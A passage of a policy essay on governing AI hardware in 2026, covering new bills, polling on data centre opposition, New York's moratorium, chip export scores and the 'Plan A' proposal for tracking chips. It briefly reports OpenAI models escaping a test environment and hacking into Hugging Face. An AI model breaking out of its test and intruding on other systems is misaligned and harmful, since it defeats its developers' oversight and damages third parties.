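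The election campaign may have done more than the break-ins to change the prospects for new laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the news site Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races and any law would still need President Trump's signature. Before the election there had been plenty of alarm and at least one finished draft, but Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026) noted that Congress had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI. Weak opposition was the driver that best fitted the earlier cases of strict control, and in 2026 the election weakened the opposition for reasons largely unconnected with hacking.

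### Did anyone treat the hardware as the danger?

The table lists the main government measures and proposals of the summer and autumn, including the June order, which came before the break-ins.

| Date | Measure | Main target | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Model | None |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Model, through the company | Measures which models are covered; one way to slow them |
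| September | Senate draft | Model and company | None in its main provisions |
| 29 September | White House accord | Company | None, though Nvidia takes part |
| 6 October | Questioning of OpenAI by Australian lawmakers | Company | None |

Hardware features most prominently in the Kill Switch Act. The bill uses the cost of the computing power spent on training to decide which models it covers, and it mentions reducing a model's share of computing power as one way to slow it down. Both provisions use computing power as a convenient means of regulating models. However many chips a company owned, the bill would apply to it only if it offered a sufficiently large and profitable AI system. The chip measures that Congress discussed that autumn arose instead from worries about China.

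A campaigner could have used OpenAI's account to blame the hardware. OpenAI acknowledged that its models used a lot of computing power to find their way out, so a tighter limit on computing power during the test might have stopped them. In Stone's terms, that could become a mechanical causal story, in which any large enough supply of chips lets a model keep trying until it finds a weakness. No official seems to have told the story that way. Lieu's office blamed the model, writing that GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue" and hacked its way into Hugging Face. This left out a second, more capable model, which OpenAI had already mentioned.

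The simplest explanation for the silence about hardware is that everybody knew whose models were involved. OpenAI admitted responsibility, could be located and could send an executive to answer questions. This fits the history of computing, in which governments mostly controlled hardware when they couldn't reach its users.

Other explanations fit the same facts. Legislators introduced bills about models and companies because those were the drafts they had ready. The break-ins caused no deaths and left no frightening pictures, so they lacked most of what makes people dread a hazard. The harm also spread through software, which gave people near a data centre no more reason to worry than people far away. One year of incidents at companies that acknowledged them is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

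Some of the public may also have blamed the hardware even though officials did not. The October questions about hacking and extinction would not have shown this, because they were about what AI might do, not what people thought should be controlled. Australia would be a good place to survey people about this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) noted that AI companies see the country as a promising place for data centres, which were already facing local opposition on other grounds.

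Officials in Washington were, if anything, more nervous about the models than about the chips. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out after the June order that the government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while keeping the best American models from people in Britain.

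## Do people oppose data centres because they fear AI?

Most Americans would now object to a data centre in their area, which makes data centres the one kind of computing hardware that the public visibly rejects. Their reasons are less clear. Large data centres use a lot of power and sometimes a lot of water, and people often oppose such buildings without thinking them dangerous. But opponents may also see a data centre as the nearest part of an AI industry that frightens them. Concern about resource use fits the evidence better, though dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition.

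### How quickly opinion turned

According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of Americans surveyed in March 2026 opposed building a data centre for AI where they lived, including 48% who strongly opposed it. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, a figure that has never exceeded 63% since Gallup adopted its current question in 2001. Gallup did not ask about danger, so these results don't show that people think data centres are more dangerous than reactors. People could oppose a data centre just because it would be noisy and bring few jobs.

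Gallup had never asked about data centres before, so the trend must come from pollsters who repeated a question. The longest series is in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Embold Research, a related firm, asked voters the same question four times for Heatmap, a climate and energy news site. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes the August poll in that series. Other outlets reported that poll as a collapse in support. Two shorter series are in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

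| Pollster | People asked | Opposed to a data centre in their area |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Registered voters | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
| Embold for Heatmap | Registered voters | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (May 2026), 75% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Adult citizens | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |
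| Rasmussen Reports | Likely voters | 52% (July 2026), 57% (November 2026) |

Opposition rises in every series, but the levels are not comparable between pollsters. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter chose that answer in the summer. Gallup's respondents had to choose a side or volunteer that they had no opinion. This difference probably explains most of the gap between Gallup's 71% and Annenberg's 49%, which come from roughly the same weeks. Likewise, Rasmussen's 57% in November doesn't mean that opposition had fallen since Heatmap's 75% in August.

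The summer's AI break-ins came too late to be the main cause. In the Heatmap series, 29 points of the 33-point increase had occurred by May. Annenberg's second survey closed on 19 July, two days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder at Hugging Face. The remaining 4 points of Heatmap's increase, recorded by August, could partly reflect that news. However, the August poll had a margin of error of 2.3 points, and if May's was similar, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.3 points.

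People object more to data centres the closer they would be to home. In April, Change Research found 53% against building them in the country generally, 65% against building them in their local area, and almost three-quarters against building them on property near their homes. This is the usual pattern in disputes over where to put something useful but unpleasant. But opposition to building them anywhere has also grown, from 14% in March 2025. By October it had reached about two-thirds, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). A preference for having them built elsewhere would not explain this opposition, but worry about national electricity prices or dislike of AI could.

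### The reasons people give

In *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, Brian Kennedy (2026) of the Pew Research Center compared answers from a survey of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August with those from January.

| Data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
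| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Negative views rose most on quality of life nearby, which covers things like noise and traffic. People were more negative in August than in January even about jobs and tax revenue, the benefits that developers usually advertise.

Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their opposition in their own words, whereas Pew gave its respondents a list of possible effects. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Gallup attributed most of the remaining opposition to concerns about AI but didn't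 give a percentage. It can't be calculated by subtracting the other shares from 100%, because one person could give several reasons.

The answer depends partly on the format of the question. In June the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) published a survey of more than 3,200 adults in which opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". Respondents also said how far five listed factors, including the development of AI, had influenced them. Nearly 80% of opponents took all five into account. AI therefore seems to be a reason that many people accept when someone suggests it but few think of first.

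Electricity is the most common worry when pollsters ask about resources directly. In December 2025, Change Research found 65% of voters very concerned about data centres' effect on energy prices, 55% about grid reliability, and 51% about local resources such as water and land. Mike Greenfield, Embold's chief executive, said in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026) that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

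Pollsters have measured dislike of AI companies less directly. VanderHart (2026) reported that nearly 75% of Oregon voters opposed tax breaks for data centres and two-thirds supported temporarily blocking new ones that serve AI. In a poll in *Data Centers* (2026), by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 61% of voters wanted Congress to turn a voluntary pledge on data centres into binding law, and only 15% thought the pledge was enough. Both polls suggest distrust of the companies, although a voter can oppose a tax break simply because it costs money.

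People who oppose data centres may not state their real reasons. Someone who fears AI has good reason to talk about water at a planning meeting, because officials can refuse a permit over water but probably not over human extinction. They have much less reason to do this in an anonymous survey, yet opponents surveyed anonymously still mostly cite water and electricity.

Environmental objections are also hard to separate from fear of AI. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reported that 53% of the 3,424 adults in a July AP-NORC poll were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%. These people are worried about AI, but mainly about the resources it consumes rather than about a model escaping its developer's control.

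### New York's moratorium

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, a week before OpenAI's statement about the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted it. King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, quoted Hochul as wanting progress without "a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution". Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists the order's concerns as electricity reliability and cost, grid capacity, fresh water use and wider environmental effects, none of which is about what an AI model might do.

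The order pauses state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres that can draw at least 50 megawatts, unless the application was already complete. The order does not affect local permits, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Despite that headline, the pause has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). It lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

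Demand for electricity was growing fast. According to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026), data centres had asked the state's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts by May, enough for about 240 facilities at the 50-megawatt threshold. State legislators had wanted to go further than Hochul, and on 4 June they passed a bill with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

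The order's exemptions are better evidence of the governor's motives than the speeches. They cover data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for AI research at New York's universities. A governor who thought AI computing was dangerous in itself would probably not exempt Empire AI by name. The exemption makes more sense if the concern was big commercial users of the grid.

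New York's 50-megawatt threshold is also a poor measure of dangerous computing. An H100 chip needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 50-megawatt data centre could run about 36,000 of them. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which does treat AI chips as dangerous, would register clusters starting at 16 H100s, or about 22 kilowatts. New York's threshold is more than 2,000 times higher, and email servers count towards it just as AI chips do.

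One later report fits this account less well. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026), published on 21 September, describes new rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting for data centre developers and operators. If such rules applied to the buildings, they would come closer to treating them as a hazard. But the rules closely resemble the state's RAISE Act, which covers companies that develop powerful AI models, so Hallum may have confused model developers with data centre developers.

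### Other halts and the November election

Officials elsewhere gave similar reasons. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told state regulators to approve no more data centres until they had audited every project waiting to join the main grid. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) describes the order as a pause. Abbott issued it 13 days after OpenAI's statement, but in E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* he talks about keeping the grid stable, not about the danger of AI. The audit covers water, cooling, tax breaks and ownership.

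Hill County, near Dallas, had approved its own one-year halt in May. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that a county commissioner cited water supplies and quality of life. The halt also covered energy storage projects, which are unrelated to AI capabilities. Residents apparently objected to more than one kind of rapid industrial building.

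Other local governments acted earlier. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026) lists a one-year ban in St. Charles, Missouri, from August 2025, along with temporary halts in several Indiana counties and in DeKalb County, Georgia.

State legislatures found it harder to impose a halt. ION Analytics (2026) counted at least 14 states where lawmakers had tried. Maine's legislature passed a bill in April that would have barred new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills supported a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one local project. Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) reported that she was worried about jobs tied to that project. Vermont's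 governor vetoed a similar bill, saying existing rules were enough. Both governors weighed economic benefits against local costs, as they might have for any other industrial project.

In the November midterm elections, candidates blamed data centres for high electricity bills, presumably because they thought this would win more votes than warning about dangerous machines. Rasmussen Reports introduced its November poll by saying that opposition to data centres had a "huge impact" on the results, but a question about local construction, asked after the vote, can't show that.

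Data centres divide the parties less sharply than many other issues. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026) reports a July poll in which 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. In Heatmap's August poll, however, Republican opponents outnumbered Republican supporters by 43 points, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). These opponents disagreed with President Trump, who has strongly supported data centres.

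### Signs that dislike of AI matters

The best evidence that dislike of AI drives some opposition to data centres comes from comparing people who like AI with people who don't. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that Americans who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centres. They were also more negative about other kinds of building, but the gap was much wider for data centres, which makes the result harder to dismiss as general negativity. Resources were still the top worry.

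*Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports the same pattern across groups of Texans polled in June.

| Group in Texas | Oppose a local data centre | Expect AI to harm the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Rural residents | 62% | 55% |
| Independents | 62% | 47% |
| Suburban residents | 60% | 54% |
| Urban residents | 45% | 36% |
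| Republicans | 44% | 40% |

Henson infers that doubts about AI are probably adding to opposition to data centres, but acknowledges that the poll did not ask people why they objected. Some people both doubt AI and oppose data centres, but expecting AI to hurt the economy is different from fearing the machines. Opposition to data centres could also increase doubts about AI. Rural Texans were more likely than urban Texans to have heard a lot about data centres (49% against 36%), so a fight over a local project may have turned some of them against AI.

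Henson also observes that earlier data centres, built for cloud computing, met comparatively little resistance in Texas. This suggests that the connection with AI matters, but the newer ones are also much larger and there are far more of them, and either change could have caused the backlash.

Two other results suggest that attitudes toward AI have a limited effect. In April, Change Research gave some voters a question that mentioned AI and others a version that described data centres as places that store information and process data. National opposition was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it, and local opposition hardly differed. But many voters must already have connected data centres with AI by then, so they may have thought of it even when the question didn't mention it.

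Annenberg's evidence is harder to dismiss. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed having a data centre nearby. That gap should have been much larger if views of AI largely determined views of data centres.

### What changes people's minds

If people object to data centres mainly because of electricity bills and water use, companies should be able to win some of them over by covering the electricity costs and using less water. Chalfant (2026) reported in October, in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, that support for statewide moratoriums softened when AI companies committed to covering related electricity costs and reducing local environmental harm. Neither commitment would reassure people who feared what AI models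 might do.

Other polls have found larger effects, but they come from groups with a message to promote. The Rainey Center reported that net support rose by 31 points when voters learned that modern data centres recycle water. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), from the clean energy advocacy group Climate Power, found in early February that voters favoured data centres running on clean energy by 25 points. Respondents heard the favourable fact without a rebuttal, which rarely happens in a planning dispute. Climate Power also conducted its poll before much of the fall in support.

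The University of Virginia researchers asked non-supporters what one-time tax rebate for each resident would make them support a local data centre. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost about $240 million in a median-sized county, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. People do not always respond to money this way when they think something is dangerous. In a Swiss study published in 1997, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that about half of residents would accept a local nuclear waste store, but only a quarter would when offered compensation. A similar effect is possible in the data centre survey, which had no comparison group without an offer. Still, most non-supporters named an amount they might expect as compensation for a nuisance.

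An experiment offers better evidence of cause and effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or none. Two texts explained that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050 without other policies. The other two warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity a year as Ireland. Each message was credited to a scientist in one version and a news article in the other, but the source made almost no difference.

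Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive texts raised the average by about 21 points, and the negative ones lowered it by about 29. The negative texts also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5 points on a scale of the same length.

The negative texts, which were only about electricity and emissions, also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. The positive texts had no clear effect on that question. So environmental complaints can make people more pessimistic about AI in general. Another possible explanation for the link that Public First and Henson found is therefore that some people dislike AI partly because of its data centres.

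Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about a data centre in participants' own neighbourhoods. Participants answered immediately after reading, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. The positive texts were about buildings, while the negative ones were about AI generally, which may be why only the negative ones changed other attitudes. Annenberg found no sign of a similar spillover outside the experiment. Local opposition rose by 12 points in about four months, but the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

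### A siting dispute or a fear of AI?

Annenberg's result is the strongest argument for treating opposition to data centres as a dispute over where they are built. Opposition rose but fear of AI did not, which suggests that growing fear was not the cause. The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI also stayed the same, at 68%.

Dislike of AI could still explain the sharp rise in opposition to data centres that Annenberg found, even though views of AI held steady. In early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres being built locally. As voters learned what the buildings were for, those who already disliked AI could have begun to oppose data centres without disliking AI any more than before. This would not explain why the heaviest users of AI, who are much more hopeful about it, oppose local data centres almost as often as people who never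 use it.

Fear of AI alone does not seem to be enough to produce mass opposition to data centres. Public First describes the backlash as uniquely American at the moment, yet in a 2025 Pew survey Italians and Australians were about as worried about AI as Americans were. The United States also has far more data centres under construction than most countries, and rising electricity bills that politicians can blame on them.

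Researchers could test this better by asking people about two buildings of the same size that used the same amount of water and power, one training AI models and the other making car parts or storing hospital records. Any extra opposition to the first would show how much AI itself contributes. Researchers could also ask opponents whether they would still object if the building ran entirely on its own clean power and recycled its water. People who still objected might fear AI, distrust the company or dislike the view, and only those who feared AI would be treating the computers as a hazard.

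## Can AI chips be controlled without controlling ordinary computers?

Some policymakers care only about the chips inside a data centre, while neighbours object to the whole site. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 without restricting phones or laptops, but the rules have affected a few of the fastest gaming cards because officials judge chips mainly by speed. Plans to track nearly every AI chip in the world would also spare home computers, at least at first. Whether they could keep doing so depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI model needs, which better training methods keep reducing.

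### Why officials look at chips

AI developers need skilled people, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could control computing power most easily, for four reasons. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can share it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. A handful of firms dominate several stages of chip production. The 2024 report is the usual source for this argument, though it credits T. Hwang with an early version in 2018. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also called computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

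Those four reasons make chips a convenient target for people worried about AI models or about China, but none of them is that chips are dangerous.

Sastry and colleagues also advised governments to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the controls, and to review periodically which chips the rules cover. They warned that chip controls would miss some dangers, such as a specialised military model that needs little computing power.

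### How a gaming card crossed the limit

The first American rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, as they must when thousands of them train one model. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links to China. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the test for links and relied on processing speed and processing speed relative to chip area.

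The department's score for speed is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, and L is the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of different lengths, its highest score counts.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card launched in 2022, can do about 165.15 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score under US export rules is 2 × 165.15 × 16, or about 5,285. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. The 2023 limit was 4,800, so the card was about 10% over.

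| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D | Gaming, in China | 4,707 | 1,008 |
| Nvidia A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| Nvidia H200 | Data centres | 15,830 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | Data centres | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | Data centres | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores higher than the A100, Nvidia's best data-centre chip in 2020. It isn't a better chip for training large models, because it has much less memory, slower memory and no fast links to other cards, none of which the score measures. The slow links had kept it off the list under the 2022 rule, but a later change meant to close a loophole for data-centre chips ended up covering the gaming card too.

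The 2023 rule did exempt consumer chips that scored below 4,800, as long as the maker didn't design or market them for data centres. Nvidia's next card down, the RTX 4080, scores about 3,120, so it didn't need a licence for China. A data-centre chip with the same score and the same small area would have needed one. The distinction between an AI chip and an ordinary one therefore depends partly on who the maker says the chip is for.

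At the end of 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for Chinese gamers, a version of its RTX 4090 graphics card with about a ninth of the processing cores switched off. Its performance score is 2% below the US export limit.

Laptops fall far below the 2023 limit. Microsoft requires laptops sold with its full set of AI features to have a processor that does at least 40 trillion operations a second, normally on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 320, a fifteenth of the limit. Ordinary processors also have export scores, on an older scale, and Intel publishes a list of them for its customers, though probably very few have looked at it.

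### The conditions of January 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a much wider system, the AI Diffusion Framework, which set licences and quotas for chips going to most of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the problem behind it: American firms had to build data centres abroad to keep up with demand, but each new site was another place from which chips could leak to China. The Trump administration scrapped the framework that May.

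President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chips if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to FDD (2025), a think tank that opposed the deal, the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put the change into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. On those figures the MI325X gets in by less than 1% and the B200 is far outside. Officials had previously refused nearly all applications to send such chips to China. They now judge each one separately if the exporter meets these conditions, among others:

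- Sales to China of a given chip cannot exceed 50% of its sales to customers in the United States, and must not delay any American order.
- The buyer must check who its own customers are, keep the chips physically secure, and stop unauthorised people from using them over the internet.
- The exporter must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

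BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the forms would take 28.3 extra hours in total. That estimate excludes testing and security, which will cost much more than the forms.

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire thinks the rule is close to unenforceable. It would let China buy a million H200s if Nvidia sold about 2 million in the United States, as analysts estimate. The most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department calls a Chinese military company, and American officials have few ways to prove that such a buyer is breaking its promises. McGuire's objection is fair, although he would ban all AI chip exports to China and so was unlikely to approve of a compromise. Officials can count chips as they leave the country, but they have much more trouble finding out what happens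 to them afterwards.

American buyers face none of these conditions, so the chip itself is controlled only for foreigners, out of distrust of the buyer.

### Bills and polls

In December 2026, Congress was about to tighten the chip export rules again. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the agreed text of the annual defence bill contained three chip measures: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200, out of China for at least 18 months.

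The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bills had been in the works for months. Lawmakers united behind them after a Senate hearing on 3 December with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, amid doubts about whether the company's leaders had obeyed export law. No AI accident pushed the bills forward. The tighter computer export rules of 1997 similarly grew out of a scandal about who was buying American machines.

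The Chip Security Act would add checks on where exported chips end up. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The Trump administration recommended location checks in July 2025, but TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that nobody had settled how the checks would work or what they would cost.

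The Reagan National Defense Survey, described in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), found that 57% of Americans wanted strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, told an audience that "over 60 per cent" were against sending China the best chips. He may have been thinking of a broader question in the same survey, in which 64% said the top priority of chip trade policy should be to stop China's military from gaining an advantage.

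Both questions were about China. They don't show whether Americans would want the government to track chips in American data centres or limit how much computing power a company may use to train a model. The polls described above on hacking, data centres and AI in general didn't cover either idea, so there is no good evidence of what the public thinks of them.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for controlling AI chips everywhere. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay AI that far exceeds human ability from 2030 to 2040, a course of action the group calls Plan A.

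Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to check that the other is keeping its word. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how this would work. First, the two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories. Next, they would trace the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centres, and sales records would help locate many of the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5%. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed data centres and let each other's inspectors in.

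Those data centres would have to publish basic facts about their work, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. The monitoring equipment doesn't fully exist yet and would take a year or two to develop. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put its cost at a few billion dollars at the start, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

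Unlike the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed, Plan A would let AI keep improving up to a limit that both countries would raise together. It is also meant to move quickly, because treaties tend to collapse and somebody could be training a dangerous model on the missing 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

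The plan depends on fear, since in the story American officials approach China only after several frightening episodes convince them that AI is getting out of control. The group is in effect preparing a draft for that moment, as Kingdon's specialists did.

### Medicines and uranium

Some readers said Plan A would lead to a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten and helped write Plan A, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the chip rules with American rules on controlled medicines, such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories and pharmacies handling these drugs must register and accept inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, although Alexander, a psychiatrist, complains about the paperwork and occasional shortages.

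He guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries, ranked by how heavily the government regulates them, to roughly the most regulated 5%. He asked a chip expert and an AI model for their own estimates, and they disagreed by 40 percentile points about where the industry ranks now.

Alexander also says that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. No government could do that in secret. The largest training run on scattered hardware so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips.

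Plan A's controls could eventually extend to ordinary chips. If the world were on course to make about twice as much consumer computing hardware as now, the options under the plan would include capping production or redesigning the chips in phones and laptops so that they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s. People could keep the computers they already had.

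Supporters of strict chip control often cite uranium as a precedent. Opponents respond that uranium has two main uses, making electricity and making bombs, so inspectors can monitor it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and opponents say there is no known way to identify dangerous uses without looking into what everyone is doing. They add that whoever controlled the world's chips would hold enormous power, which could help make an authoritarian government permanent. These objections apply to the strictest plans, and someone can accept them and still support export limits and customer checks.

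| Point of comparison | Uranium | Controlled medicines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate uses | Mainly electricity | Treating particular illnesses | Very many |
| Who holds it | Governments and licensed firms | Pharmacies and millions of patients | Mostly large companies |
| How easy it is to find | Gives off radiation | Hard to trace once sold | Easy in large clusters, hard one at a time |
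| Whether use consumes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether anyone can copy the harmful product | No | No | Yes, if it is a trained model |
| Whether the state watches the final user | No | Yes | Depends on the rule |

Alexander has the stronger argument about ownership, because a few large companies own most AI chips. Inspectors would therefore have fewer places to visit than the officials who regulate pharmacies.

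But his own example weakens his case when it comes to the final user. American pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can read. The database tracks patients, and most people accept this because it covers only a few kinds of drug. The equivalent for chips would be a record of everyone who rents time on them. The January 2026 rule already requires something like this for a few countries by making exporters list remote users.

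How much inspectors need to know depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, they need to know how many chips ran together and for how long, which they could learn without reading anybody's data. The opponents' point about countless uses matters less for this kind of limit. To stop people from using a finished model for hacking, somebody has to look at what they ask it to do, because a request to break into a network can look just like a request to test one. Since most AI computing goes into running models, rules against misuse would reach far more people than rules on training. Plan A's requirement to prove which code is running falls between the two in how much inspectors need to know.

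Companies already do some of this monitoring. Alexander points to a February 2026 shooting in Canada that killed eight people. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the killer's account over violent messages, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police. He is right that AI users have less privacy than many suppose, but they might not accept the same monitoring from a government.

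He also claims that the Trump administration "quietly enacted" several comparable chip controls in January 2026, including customer checks and laboratory tests, and that no one complained. The checks and tests are real, but they apply only to exporters seeking licences for China and Macau. Plan A's rules would apply to Google's data centres in Iowa, and Americans may well object more to that.

Neither analogy deals with copying. A swallowed pill is gone and a stolen bomb can't be duplicated, but anyone with a copy of a trained model can make more. Plan A therefore stops companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download, after 2030. People could keep their gaming cards and go on running old models, but would get no new models. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom, and he worries that a government might adopt the ban but drop the parts of the plan meant to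 spread power among more companies and countries. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for giving great detail on making chips visible to governments and much less on how those governments would make decisions.

### Better algorithms

All of these controls assume that a dangerous model needs a lot of hardware. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that make this less certain. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is lower than outsiders had generally guessed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits better algorithms and considers training compute a poor guide to what a model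 can do. He would rather base limits on tests of finished models, among other things. Kaplan isn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic would have to comply with whatever limits governments choose, but no outsider has better figures for Anthropic's models.

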